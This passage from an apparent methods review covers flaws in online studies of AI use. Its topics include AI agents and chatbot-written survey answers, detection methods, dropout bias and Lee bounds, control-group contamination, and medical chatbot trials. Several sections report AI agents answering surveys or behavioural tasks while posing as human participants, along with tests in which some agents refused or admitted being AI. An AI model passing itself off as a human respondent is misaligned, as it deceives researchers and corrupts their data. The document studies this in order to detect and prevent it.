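*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) gives higher figures. Its authors, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, used tests that separated three AI agents from verified humans, and 6% to 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed them. The Association for Psychological Science gives the rates as about 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk. Some humans fail as well, including 2.4% of those tested in person. If every agent fails and online humans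 fail as often as people in person do, then

share of agents = (failure rate − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024)

The resulting estimates are about 4% for Prolific, 8% for CloudResearch and 39% for MTurk. They are probably too high, because people at home are more careless than people being watched. Both studies found far more suspicious responses on MTurk than on Prolific, and this agreement is more informative than either study's percentages.

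Companies' own figures are lower. Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived* reports that CloudResearch, which previously found no agents, has now detected them in less than 0.1% of its traffic. Most were easy to catch, but a handful were impressive. The company keeps its detection methods secret to protect them from fraudsters, so outsiders can't check the figure. In *Searching for survey bots*, Gasior (2026) gave 200 American respondents visual puzzles that AI models found hard in March 2026. He estimated that at most 2% to 3% of the respondents could be bots, and thought most of those suspected were inattentive people. He works for the survey company Conjointly, whose usual quality checks had already removed 109 other respondents.

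### The argument over reaction times

Some psychologists hoped that tasks measuring reaction times in milliseconds would be safer than questionnaires. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues warned in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (February 2026) that bots might already be taking such tasks. They had found unusual patterns in one of their Prolific datasets, including in the spread of reaction times and in how similar each one was to the one before.

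In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026), Chetverikov reanalysed data from an online study and compared it with data from a similar task done offline. He concluded that unusual reaction times are not evidence of bots. He also argued that building a bot for one particular task would cost more than it could earn.

In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), by Özüdoğru and colleagues, Van der Stigchel's group accepted the reanalysis and withdrew the claim that their markers showed bots were present. But they also published videos of bots completing three standard types of behavioural experiment. They made the bots just by prompting an AI model, and Chetverikov's economic argument is weaker if that is enough. The videos show that agents can do these tasks, but nobody has shown that they are doing them in real studies.

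### What AI-written answers do to a study of AI

AI-written answers are a problem in any study, but in a study of AI they also distort the comparison between people and models. If a share *q* of participants let a model answer for them, the average answer becomes

observed average = (1 − q) × people's average + q × model's average

Suppose people's trust in chatbots averages 4 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a model always answers 5. If 30% of participants use the model to answer, the average rises to 4.3 and the standard deviation falls to 1.34. People then appear to trust chatbots more and agree with each other more than they actually do. If only 1% use the model, the average rises to 4.01, which is too little to notice.

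Several of Xu and Malkin's results fit this pattern. Flagged participants gave longer answers to an open question about data handling (a median of 31 words against 12), and their answers covered more themes but resembled each other more closely. Of the flagged participants, 11.1% wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with 29.6% of the others. They were also more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Nobody knows whether flagged participants used AI for the multiple-choice questions, so some of these differences may come from careless clicking on MTurk.

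How AI-written answers affect an experiment depends on how the model reacts to the conditions. If it gives the same answers in every condition, it dilutes the result, as random answers do. In one simulation, AI help with 10% of answers reduced a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. Sehgal and colleagues attribute this simulation to *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026), which analysed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants. But a model may react more strongly than people do. If the conditions differ by 0.2 points among people and by 1 point among model-written answers, and 10% of answers come from the model, the measured difference will be 0.28 points. An agent that has guessed the hypothesis would also inflate the difference.

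Chatbot rankings are also vulnerable, because a voter may ask ChatGPT which of two replies is better and submit its answer as their own. Sehgal and colleagues found that 55% of AI-assisted submissions contained AI content in subjective answers, such as preferences and evaluations. Participants in a no-AI group may also use AI for the task itself, which undermines the comparison even if they answer every survey question honestly.

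Suspicion of AI can affect answers even when nobody uses it. Rilla and colleagues point out that participants who suspect their partner in an experiment is a machine may trust it less or cooperate differently. A study that compares people told they are talking to a human with people who know they are talking to a chatbot will underestimate the difference if many in the first group don't believe what they were told.

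### Defences in order of evidence

The evidence is strongest for choosing the platform carefully. Three studies with different methods all found far more suspicious responses on MTurk than on Prolific. A panel that charges more per respondent can also cost less per usable respondent. Bradley (2026) reports in *The AI agent debate in online research* that, in the 10-platform study, each respondent who met a strict quality standard cost $8.26 from panels that manage their own participants and $74.43 from companies that pool them. Bradley is Prolific's chief executive and was advertising his own kind of panel, but the direction of the difference is plausible because discarding most respondents raises the cost of each usable one. Researchers still have to trust the platform they choose. *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* documents irregularities on Prolific and argues that researchers have little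 ability to verify who takes part.

Researchers can also record typing and pasting, which supplied most of the evidence in Xu and Malkin's study and sometimes reveals an obvious trace of AI use. One participant pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", a label from ChatGPT's interface, and deleted those words before submitting. Rules for flagging pasted text need changing for chat studies, where participants normally paste in material such as an email they want help with. Researchers can apply the rules to the questionnaire and look in the chat only for people who copy the chatbot's questions out and paste answers back. Logging only the time and length of each paste would better protect participants' privacy but lose clues like the ChatGPT label.

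Answers to open questions can show signs of AI use. When Xu and Malkin asked whom participants would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the 153 other participants did; the others mostly chose relatives, friends or performers. The evidence is weaker than for pasting, because it comes from one small survey and the typical answers will change with each new model. Open questions also cover only part of the problem, since 53% of assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers. Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not examine these answers.

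Asking people not to use AI is easy, but the evidence that it works is inconclusive. In Xu and Malkin's study, the fall from 8% to 0% was a difference of only four people. Rilla and colleagues report that in a separate experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, up to 24% of workers used AI after being asked not to. Participants risk little by ignoring the request, since researchers paid for all 60 submissions that Sehgal's team found to have broken an explicit ban and for which a payment decision had been made.

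When asked afterwards whether they had used AI, 39% of MTurk participants said yes, but nobody on Prolific did, including the participants who had been flagged. In February 2026 tests of commercial AI agents, Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times when the survey asked for human answers. Google's Gemini refused every survey, and Perplexity's agent admitted to being AI in 27 of the 28 surveys it completed. A program designed to deceive would not refuse or admit to being AI.

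Identity checks come last because nobody has published an independent test of how much they reduce AI use. CloudResearch requires a government ID and a matching selfie, and collects device details and session recordings. This should make it harder for one person to run many accounts, but a verified person can still use a chatbot or start an agent. Researchers who add their own identity checks can also do harm.

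Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested an identity check for the Pew Research Center in November 2024. He asked 11,114 Americans for a name and address and looked for them in a national voter file. Half declined to give their details, and the check would have removed 64% of the sample in total. But those who declined were the better respondents. Only 3% of them answered "yes" to ten or more of 15 yes-or-no questions, compared with 12% of those who gave their details. Answering "yes" that often is a sign of careless or dishonest answering. Many honest people care about their privacy, and some dishonest ones supplied details that matched a real voter.

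A participant falsely accused of using AI may lose payment or access to future work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers said they had seen AI use. Of those 44, 28 had relied on an AI-like style as a sign, 28 had relied on unusually fast completion, and 17 had rejected submissions. Speed is a doubtful sign, since flagged participants in Xu and Malkin's study were, if anything, slower, and Sehgal's team found that AI help was more common in longer sessions.

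When AI use is rare, even a good detector can flag more innocent participants than AI users. Suppose it catches 80% of assisted submissions and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If 10 of 1,000 submissions are assisted, it will flag 8 of them and about 20 others, so roughly 70% of flagged participants will be innocent. If 80 are assisted, the share falls to about 22%. Researchers should therefore pay flagged participants unless they have direct evidence of AI use, and report results both with and without them. Removing suspected AI users after random assignment can unbalance the groups, as any exclusion at that stage can, so researchers should ask an open-ended question and log pasting before assignment.

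Platforms can judge people on more evidence than any single study provides. In Sehgal's data, removing the 5% of workers with the most assisted submissions would have cut the rate from 1.0% to 0.4%. No individual researcher could have found those workers, because each person takes part in a given study only once or twice. A platform could combine weak signals from hundreds of studies, but it would then need to let workers appeal, since a mistaken label would affect all their future work.

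## Dropout, non-use and self-chosen use after random assignment

Excluding suspected AI users after random assignment can unbalance the conditions, and so can participants dropping out. Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if researchers analyze everyone who was assigned. Participants choose whether to finish the study, whether to open the chatbot and how much to use it, and their assigned condition may influence those choices.

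### How dropout produces false findings

In *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, Zhou and Fishbach (2016) ran standard social psychology experiments online and saw 30% to 50% of participants quit before the end. When they analyzed only those who finished, they reached some absurd conclusions. For example, recalling a few happy events seemed to take more effort than recalling many, presumably because people who struggled to recall many had quit.

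Dropout also helped make it look as if imagining applying eyeliner caused weight loss. Collins reports in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* that participants who wrote about eyeliner weighed about 23 pounds less than those who wrote about aftershave. Many people had left when they saw the writing task, and women made up 43% of those who stayed to write about eyeliner, compared with 30% for aftershave. That 13-point difference would account for only about 4 pounds of the gap, since American men weigh roughly 30 pounds more than women on average. Other differences between the two groups who stayed, or chance, must account for the rest.

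The same problem can produce a more believable result than the eyeliner one. Zhou and Fishbach asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them explain it in writing, and then asked everyone again. In the writing group 36% dropped out, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody dropped out of the other group. Among those who remained, explaining a position appeared to increase support for restrictions.

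Suppose each group has 100 people, half of them supporters of gun control, and the writing task changes nobody's mind. If 30 opponents and 6 supporters drop out of the writing group, 44 of the remaining 64 people, or 69%, are supporters. Support in the other group is still 50%, so dropout alone makes the task seem to raise support by 19 points.

In another experiment, Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout by telling people how important it was not to quit partway through and having them type the sentence "I will answer open-ended questions". They call this a partial remedy. If 18 people left the writing group in the example instead of 36, and 15 of them were opponents, supporters would still make up 57% of those remaining, a false gain of 7 points. Like attention checks, these warnings should come before assignment.

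### Reporting who left each condition

Many researchers still say nothing about dropout. In *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023) checked all 131 experimental articles that one specialist journal published from 2014 to 2021 and found that 60% never mentioned it. Another 33 reported dropout, but only three of those clearly analysed it and adjusted for it.

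Lo and her co-authors recommend plotting dropout question by question for each condition. Early dropout unrelated to the treatment mainly limits whom the results apply to, while dropout during or after the treatment can bias the comparison between conditions. Survey companies often deliver only completed responses, so researchers should negotiate for the partial ones before the study starts.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them. The researchers exported all unfinished responses, sorted them by the last page submitted, and counted dropout from the last page that all conditions shared. From that point, 6.3% of the control group did not finish, compared with 8.2% and 8.1% of the two groups that saw a disclosure. These differences were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

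Dropout can bias a study even when a test finds no significant difference in dropout rates between conditions. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of conversations with a voice AI, 168 of the 870 people who passed the first attention check (19.3%) left before answering the main question. The researchers compared overall dropout across conditions, got a p-value of 0.064 and concluded that there was no evidence of a difference. That result is little reassurance when so many people left and the p-value is so close to the usual cutoff of 0.05. Even if the rates were equal, different kinds of people could have left each condition.

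Recording why people left is also useful. In one experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested AI conversations about conspiracy theories, 5.1% of people in one condition dropped out, compared with 2.8% overall. The logs showed that eight of the 26 people who left had received no AI message because the first call to the model had failed. Dropout in that condition was still higher without those cases, so the fault explained only some of the difference.

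Researchers who recruit through a marketplace have a harder time finding out what kind of people dropped out. Prolific hides the demographic details of anyone who returns a study, as 86 of the 91 people who dropped out did in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026). Researchers can ask for the details they need before assignment and save the answers themselves, as long as the consent form says what happens to the data of people who leave.

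Participants who stay in a study but submit no work also count as dropout. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment with employees working in pairs, gave some pairs a demanding procedure for using AI together. On the second task, 55% of those pairs produced no document, compared with 37% of the other pairs. Comparing only the finished documents would have left out many of the pairs that had struggled with the procedure.

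### Working out how much dropout could matter

Researchers can't know what the missing people would have answered, but they can calculate the most extreme possibilities. In the gun-control example, 44 of the original 100 people in the writing group are known supporters. If all 36 missing people were opponents, support would be 44%, and if all were supporters, it would be 80%. Support in the other group is 50%, so the effect of writing is between −6 and +30 percentage points. This range includes the true effect, which is zero.

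For a yes-or-no question, this range is as wide as the share of people missing, here 36 points. If both groups lose people, its width is the sum of the two shares. Losing 3% from each group leaves a 6-point range, which may be narrow enough to be useful, but losing 30% from each leaves a 60-point range, which almost never is.

When the outcome is a score, the economist David Lee's method usually gives a narrower range. Suppose 90 of 100 participants stay in the chatbot group and average 60 on a 100-point scale, while all 100 stay in the control group and average 50, with a standard deviation of 15. Researchers remove the ten highest control scores, so that both groups have 90 people, and compare the averages. Then they restore those scores and remove the ten lowest instead. If the control scores follow a bell curve, their average is about 47 after the first cut and 53 after the second, so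 the effect lies between about 7 and 13 points. Giving the ten missing people scores of 0 or 100 would produce a range of 4 to 14.

Lee bounds assume that the condition affects dropout in only one direction. In this example, that means nobody who finished the chat would have quit the control task. The bounds also apply only to people who would have finished in either condition, so they exclude anyone who quit because of the chatbot.

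Dropout in studies of AI persuasion often differs between conditions, because some people dislike arguing with a chatbot. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people left while an AI was arguing against their belief, three left during a chat on an unrelated subject, and none left while reading a list of information. The main analysis used the initial answers of those who left as their final answers, which assumes that the conversation would not have changed their minds. Lee bounds excluded zero for every effect that was significant in the main analysis.

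Lee bounds account for uneven dropout between groups, but not for chance. In the misinformation study, 74 of the 91 people who dropped out left during the briefing pages at the start. The two groups that learned about manipulation strategies lost 25 and 17 people there, while the other groups lost 10 or 11 each. One main effect was 0.23 on the study's scale, with bounds from 0.05 to 0.43, so dropout alone could not have reversed it. But the sample was so small that the confidence interval around those bounds ran from −0.28 to 0.76, so chance could not be ruled out.

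Dropout does less harm when few participants leave. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four studies that lost between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants after the treatment. Dropout differed by condition in two of them, but the Lee bounds on AI's advantage over human persuaders stayed above zero.

Researchers can instead weight the participants who finished, as they do to correct for uneven recruitment. Weighting gives a single estimate instead of a range, but again corrects only for measured traits. Researchers can also contact some of the people who left and offer them more money to answer the final questions. Lo and her co-authors rank this below the cheaper methods because of its cost, although it is the only method that collects any of the missing answers.

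### People who stay but do not use the AI

Some participants complete every survey but never open the chatbot. Researchers can then estimate two effects. The effect of the offer compares everyone assigned to the chatbot with everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not they used it. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that it reflects real conditions, in which not everyone adopts a tool they are offered, and that people who don't use the tool dilute the estimate. The effect of use, or complier average causal effect, is the effect on people who use the chatbot because they were offered it:

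effect of use = effect of the offer / (share using it in the offered group − share using it in the control group)

The career-reflection trial that Nepal and colleagues audited assigned 222 people to the agent, and 185 of them (five-sixths) started at least one conversation. If offering the agent had raised some outcome by 5 points, using it would have raised that outcome by 5 ÷ (5/6), or 6 points.

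Comparing the 185 users directly with the control group would give a different answer. Suppose that people who would start a conversation score 50 without the agent, and people who would not start one score 40.

| | Would start (five-sixths) | Would not start (one-sixth) | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 50 | 40 | 48.3 |
| Group offered the agent | 56 | 40 | 53.3 |

The offer adds 5 points and use adds 6. But the users' average of 56 is 7.7 points above the control group's average, because the control group still includes lower-scoring people who would never have started.

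The calculation assumes that nobody in the control group used the agent and that the offer made no difference to people who ignored it. The second assumption would fail if the invitation led a participant who never opened the agent to think more about their career. The calculation also requires final answers from everyone who was assigned, which is the least plausible assumption here because most of the 37 people who never started had dropped out early. On a 100-point scale, 37 missing answers out of 222 would leave a range of possible averages almost 17 points wide, far larger than the 5-point effect.

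The sample shrinks further in later analyses. In the trial's Prolific study, 138 people were in the agent group. Of them, 122 started a conversation, 107 had the complete records needed to link their conversations with their final answers, and 89 of those 107 had one-month follow-up data. Findings from the smaller groups describe people who were willing to continue.

The estimated effect of use also depends on how use is defined. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. A strict cutoff makes the effect of use look too large if researchers divide the effect of the offer by the compliance rate. Someone who used the tool for half of the tasks would count as a non-user, but any benefit they got would still be part of the effect of the offer. The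 guidelines recommend making the effect of the offer the main result and treating the effect of use as an additional check.

### Control groups that use AI anyway

The opposite problem occurs when participants in the control group use AI even though they aren't supposed to. People at home can usually open a chatbot in another browser tab. *Principles and Guidelines* describes this contamination as likely in online studies.

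*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates how many control participants used AI on their own in an experiment that gave other participants an AI assistant for a task. During the task, 31% of the control group left the page, compared with 19% of the group with the assistant. The researchers checked the control participants who left and found direct evidence of AI use for 6% of the whole control group. Another 7% had sudden jumps in word count like those of people using the assistant. The total of 13% may be too low because these checks would miss anyone who used a chatbot on their phone without leaving the page.

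AI use in the two groups therefore differed by about 70 percentage points instead of 100, so the measured effect of the offer was smaller than it would have been if no one in the control group had used AI. If the offer added 5 points, using AI would add about 7 (5 ÷ 0.70), assuming the chatbots that control participants found on their own were as useful as the one in the study. If another 10% of the control group had used AI undetected, the estimate would rise to about 8.

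Researchers can also try to prevent contamination. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) let the control group use Google but turned off its AI summaries and blocked the major AI sites. The researchers accepted that students don't normally search the web this way. Stricter blocking gives a cleaner comparison between AI and no AI, but makes the control group's conditions less like everyday life. A control group that keeps its usual tools, including AI, is better for measuring what a new product adds.

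A ban on AI also gives people a reason to quit. Some of METR's developers, for example, left tasks unfinished after learning that they could not use AI for them. *Principles and Guidelines* advises giving control participants a similar page without the AI features, which may make the ban less noticeable.

### The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI experiment

Even when everyone in a study uses the chatbot, people choose how much they use it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied whether four weeks of using ChatGPT affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They randomly assigned people to nine conditions that combined three kinds of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, such as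 reflecting on what they were grateful for; non-personal, such as whether remote work reduces productivity; or anything they liked). The 981 people in the analysis exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

The joint statement *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (March 2025) reported mixed effects. Voice chatbots were associated with better well-being when used briefly and worse outcomes with longer daily use. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness, but with less dependence at moderate levels of use. The researchers later revised the paper, and the abstract of the new version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports detecting no significant effects of the experimental conditions. The one consistent pattern it describes is that people who chose to use the chatbot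 more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The early findings depended on how much people used the chatbot, which the researchers had not assigned. A more engaging voice chatbot might persuade mildly interested people to talk for half an hour, while only the most devoted would type to a text chatbot for that long. The half-hour users of the two chatbots would then be different kinds of people. Montgomery and colleagues warned about this bias in analyses that condition on something measured after treatment.

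The revised result is more trustworthy, but the kind of chatbot may still make a difference. With about 327 people using each kind, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. Dropout adds further doubt, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study, and the researchers excluded some people after assignment. The experiment also can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than not using it, because every condition included a chatbot.

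The link between heavier use and worse outcomes has several possible explanations, including that people who were already worse off chose to use the chatbot more. Suppose chatbots have no effect, and that 300 of 900 participants are lonely and score 60 on a loneliness scale while the other 600 score 40. If 60% of the lonely people and 20% of the others become heavy users, heavy users will average 52 and light users 44, an 8-point gap caused entirely by who chose to chat more.

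Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for changes during the study. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries in which loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for companionship, and such use predicted later loneliness. In their joint statement, OpenAI and the Media Lab acknowledge that the experiment could not establish the causal effects of daily use.

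### Assigning how much people use AI

Researchers have to assign chatbot use to find out whether the use itself causes harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people either to chat every day with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games. After 21 days, the 183 participants showed no overall difference between groups in loneliness or human relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). A sample that small could easily have missed a modest effect.

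Researchers can also take AI away from people who already use it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device, but it could not detect the use of other assistants on a phone. The 14-day group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and reported seeing more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered a follow-up survey.

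This is better evidence of cause than a link with voluntary use, because people were randomly assigned to stop. The effect of stopping did not depend on how much time people had reported spending with AI each day. If heavy daily use made people lonely, the heaviest users should have benefited most. The effect was larger for people who had held their accounts longer. The researchers did not assign daily use or account age, so neither result shows what would happen if someone used AI for more hours or more years.

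The trial also had incomplete compliance and uneven dropout. Among those who finished, 81% of the 14-day group fully complied, compared with 92% of the one-day group. More unusually, the control group lost more people, with 74.3% of the one-day group finishing compared with 85.9% of the 14-day group. This was probably because the longer break earned a bonus of $80 and the shorter one $5.71. Zhao and her co-authors weighted the finishers to account for dropout and found similar results. But if final loneliness scores followed a bell curve with the same spread as at the start, Lee bounds would run from about −0.35 to +0.15 standard deviations, so dropout alone could account for the whole reduction. Paying both groups the same for finishing the surveys, with a separate payment for giving up AI, did not prevent the uneven dropout. A larger completion payment for the one-day group might have.

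## Comparing remote results with the laboratory, benchmarks and simulated users

Even if few participants drop out, a remote study can produce wrong results because people at home may not behave as the researchers assumed. Researchers look for such errors by comparing remote results with those from the same experiment in a laboratory, with the AI system's score on a test without users, or with conversations in which a second AI model plays the user.

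### The same lesson at home and in the laboratory

The Copenhagen team ran its virus lesson in both settings, with the same questions before and after. *Conducting Unsupervised Virtual Reality User Studies Online* reports effect sizes, the average gains in standard deviations. For facts, the effect size was 1.6 at home and 2.6 in the laboratory. For concepts, which participants had to explain or apply, it was 0.7 at home and 0.9 in the laboratory.

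Both groups learned, but the laboratory group appears to have learned more. The setting alone can't explain the gap, because the online group was mostly men who owned headsets, while the laboratory group was mostly female students. The online group also received a $15 gift certificate, and the laboratory group received course credit.

Inattention probably explains part of the gap. If the 13% at home and the 3% in the laboratory who did not improve had gained nothing, and everyone else had gained equally, the average gain would be about 10% smaller at home, but the effect size for facts was 38% smaller. Scores also varied more at home, and a wider spread makes the effect size smaller for the same gain. For example, a gain of 4 points is an effect of 2.6 if the standard deviation is 1.54 points, but 1.6 if it is 2.5 points. The two groups' gains in points may therefore have been closer than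 the effect sizes suggest.

Most people learn something from a lesson wherever they take it, so finding a gain in both settings is weak evidence that remote results match laboratory results. The experiment mainly tested how a virtual guide affects learning, and comparing overall gains does not show whether the guide had the same effect in both settings. A stricter comparison would recruit one group of people, randomly assign each to take part at home or in the laboratory, and check whether the difference between conditions is the same in both settings.

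### Two laboratory experiments repeated with volunteers

Huber and Gajos (2020), in *Conducting online virtual environment experiments with uncompensated, unsupervised samples*, repeated two older experiments on the volunteer site LabintheWild.

In the first, 311 people from 52 countries tried to escape from virtual mazes. Men escaped faster and made fewer wrong turns, as in the laboratory. But in the original study, the gap in errors between men and women grew with practice, and its authors concluded that men learned the mazes faster. Online, women improved faster, cutting their times by an average of 6% per attempt, compared with 3% for men.

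The online version gave people three attempts at each maze instead of the original's five, and used fewer decision points. The 311 also include only people who finished all six runs. Volunteers who kept getting lost could leave freely, and if they did, the remaining group would appear to learn faster than volunteers in general.

The second experiment tested whether people negotiate more confidently when they appear tall in a virtual world. Participants split an imaginary $100 with an animated opponent. The original had 50 students, and the online version had 1,334 volunteers, who played against a computer program.

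| Measure | Original: short, tall | Online: short, tall |
|---|---|---|
| Amount kept in the first offer | $55, $54 | $63, $68 (significant) |
| Amount kept in the second offer | $52, $61 (significant) | $63, $68 (significant) |
| Accepted an unfair offer | 72%, 38% (significant) | 24%, 19% |

Only the second offer gave the same result in both studies, and its effect size fell from 1.23 to 0.34. Even 0.34 may be too high, because the significance test that Huber and Gajos report for this measure implies an effect of only about 0.10 if the two groups were of similar size.

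Huber and Gajos suspect that the effect shrank because their version was simpler and less immersive. The original study may also have exaggerated the effect. Even if its 50 students had been split into only two groups of 25, a difference would have needed to be about 0.57 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true effect is 0.34, a study of that size can reach significance only if it overstates the effect by at least two-thirds. A smaller effect online therefore does not prove that the online study is worse.

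Researchers planning a remote version of a laboratory experiment should allow for a smaller effect. Detecting an effect of 1.23 with 80% probability takes about a dozen people per group, while detecting 0.34 takes about 136.

Huber and Gajos also found no sign that the effect of height depended on the device. But only 27 of the 1,645 participants in the two experiments wore a headset, so this is weak evidence about headset users.

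### Medical questions with and without a user

The easiest comparison for a study of an AI system is with the system's own benchmark score, which involves no users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores predict how well people do with a chatbot's help.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill in everyday life, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

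The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK through Prolific and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined themselves as the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group supplied 600 answers.

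Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, and did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing the action.

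Dropout is unlikely to explain these results, because between 20 and 30 people left each group after seeing their assigned tool. The researchers also replaced 98 people in the GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups because the models had failed to reply. This fault is also unlikely to explain the results, because it didn't affect the Command R+ group, which also did worse than the control group at naming conditions.

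### Where the information was lost

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Participants who then named one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | At most 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | At most 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | At most 34.5% |

The first loss happened because participants gave the models less information than the full scenarios contained. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any more symptoms. One participant given the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

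Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would have asked about.

The second loss happened when participants left about half or more of the chatbots' correct suggestions out of their answers. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Choosing at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

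The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between models and people because it counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favors long lists. If each condition named had an independent 34% chance of being relevant, an answer naming one condition would be correct 34% of the time and an answer naming five would be correct 87% of the time. Choosing a course of action avoids this problem because models and people alike pick one of five options. On that task the gap was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

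Bean and colleagues compared the participants' results with the models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models' exam scores were higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing the action. The two sets of scores were also largely unrelated, so a high exam score did not indicate which scenarios people would handle well. Researchers therefore could not estimate people's results by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam scores.

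### Do the results hold for real patients and newer models?

The participants in this study were role-playing patients, which could make chatbots look either better or worse than they are. Participants had a doctor's description of the symptoms, which real patients lack. But real patients can feel where it hurts, can answer questions the description does not cover, and have much more reason to get the answer right. Participants received £2.25 however they answered. The scenarios also covered common conditions, and the results might differ for rare ones.

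The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is a Chinese trial that ended in July 2025, listed in Syfrah (2025), a copy of its trial registry entry. The trial randomly assigned 6,360 people to use either DeepSeek's models or a search engine on one of 48 written cases. Participants answered before and after using the tool, so the researchers can measure how much each tool changed their answers. The entry contains no results.

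In the trial, the researchers excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes and people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. These exclusions could bias the comparison because they were made after assignment and used a different cutoff for each group.

Other tests of newer systems have used written cases without real users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Of the three models tested in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the best answers to questions about breathing problems, but all three made major safety errors. The paper states that the results do not establish that patients can safely use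 the models unsupervised.

*MedRoundsQA* (2026) is more relevant to the first loss because it tests how well models ask questions. AI models and junior doctors interviewed the same simulated patients in 60 difficult cases. The doctors diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly and the models 27%, and the doctors needed 40% fewer turns.

None of these tests shows whether people now do better with a chatbot than with a search engine. Models that ask better questions should reduce the first loss. To reduce the second, replies would have to make clear which of several possibilities matters most, and a model's test score does not measure that.

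### Exam questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared AI alone, people alone and people with AI on the same 396 multiple-choice questions from the mathematics, physics and moral reasoning parts of MMLU. In the main study, 650 Prolific workers each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot running on either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They earned $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

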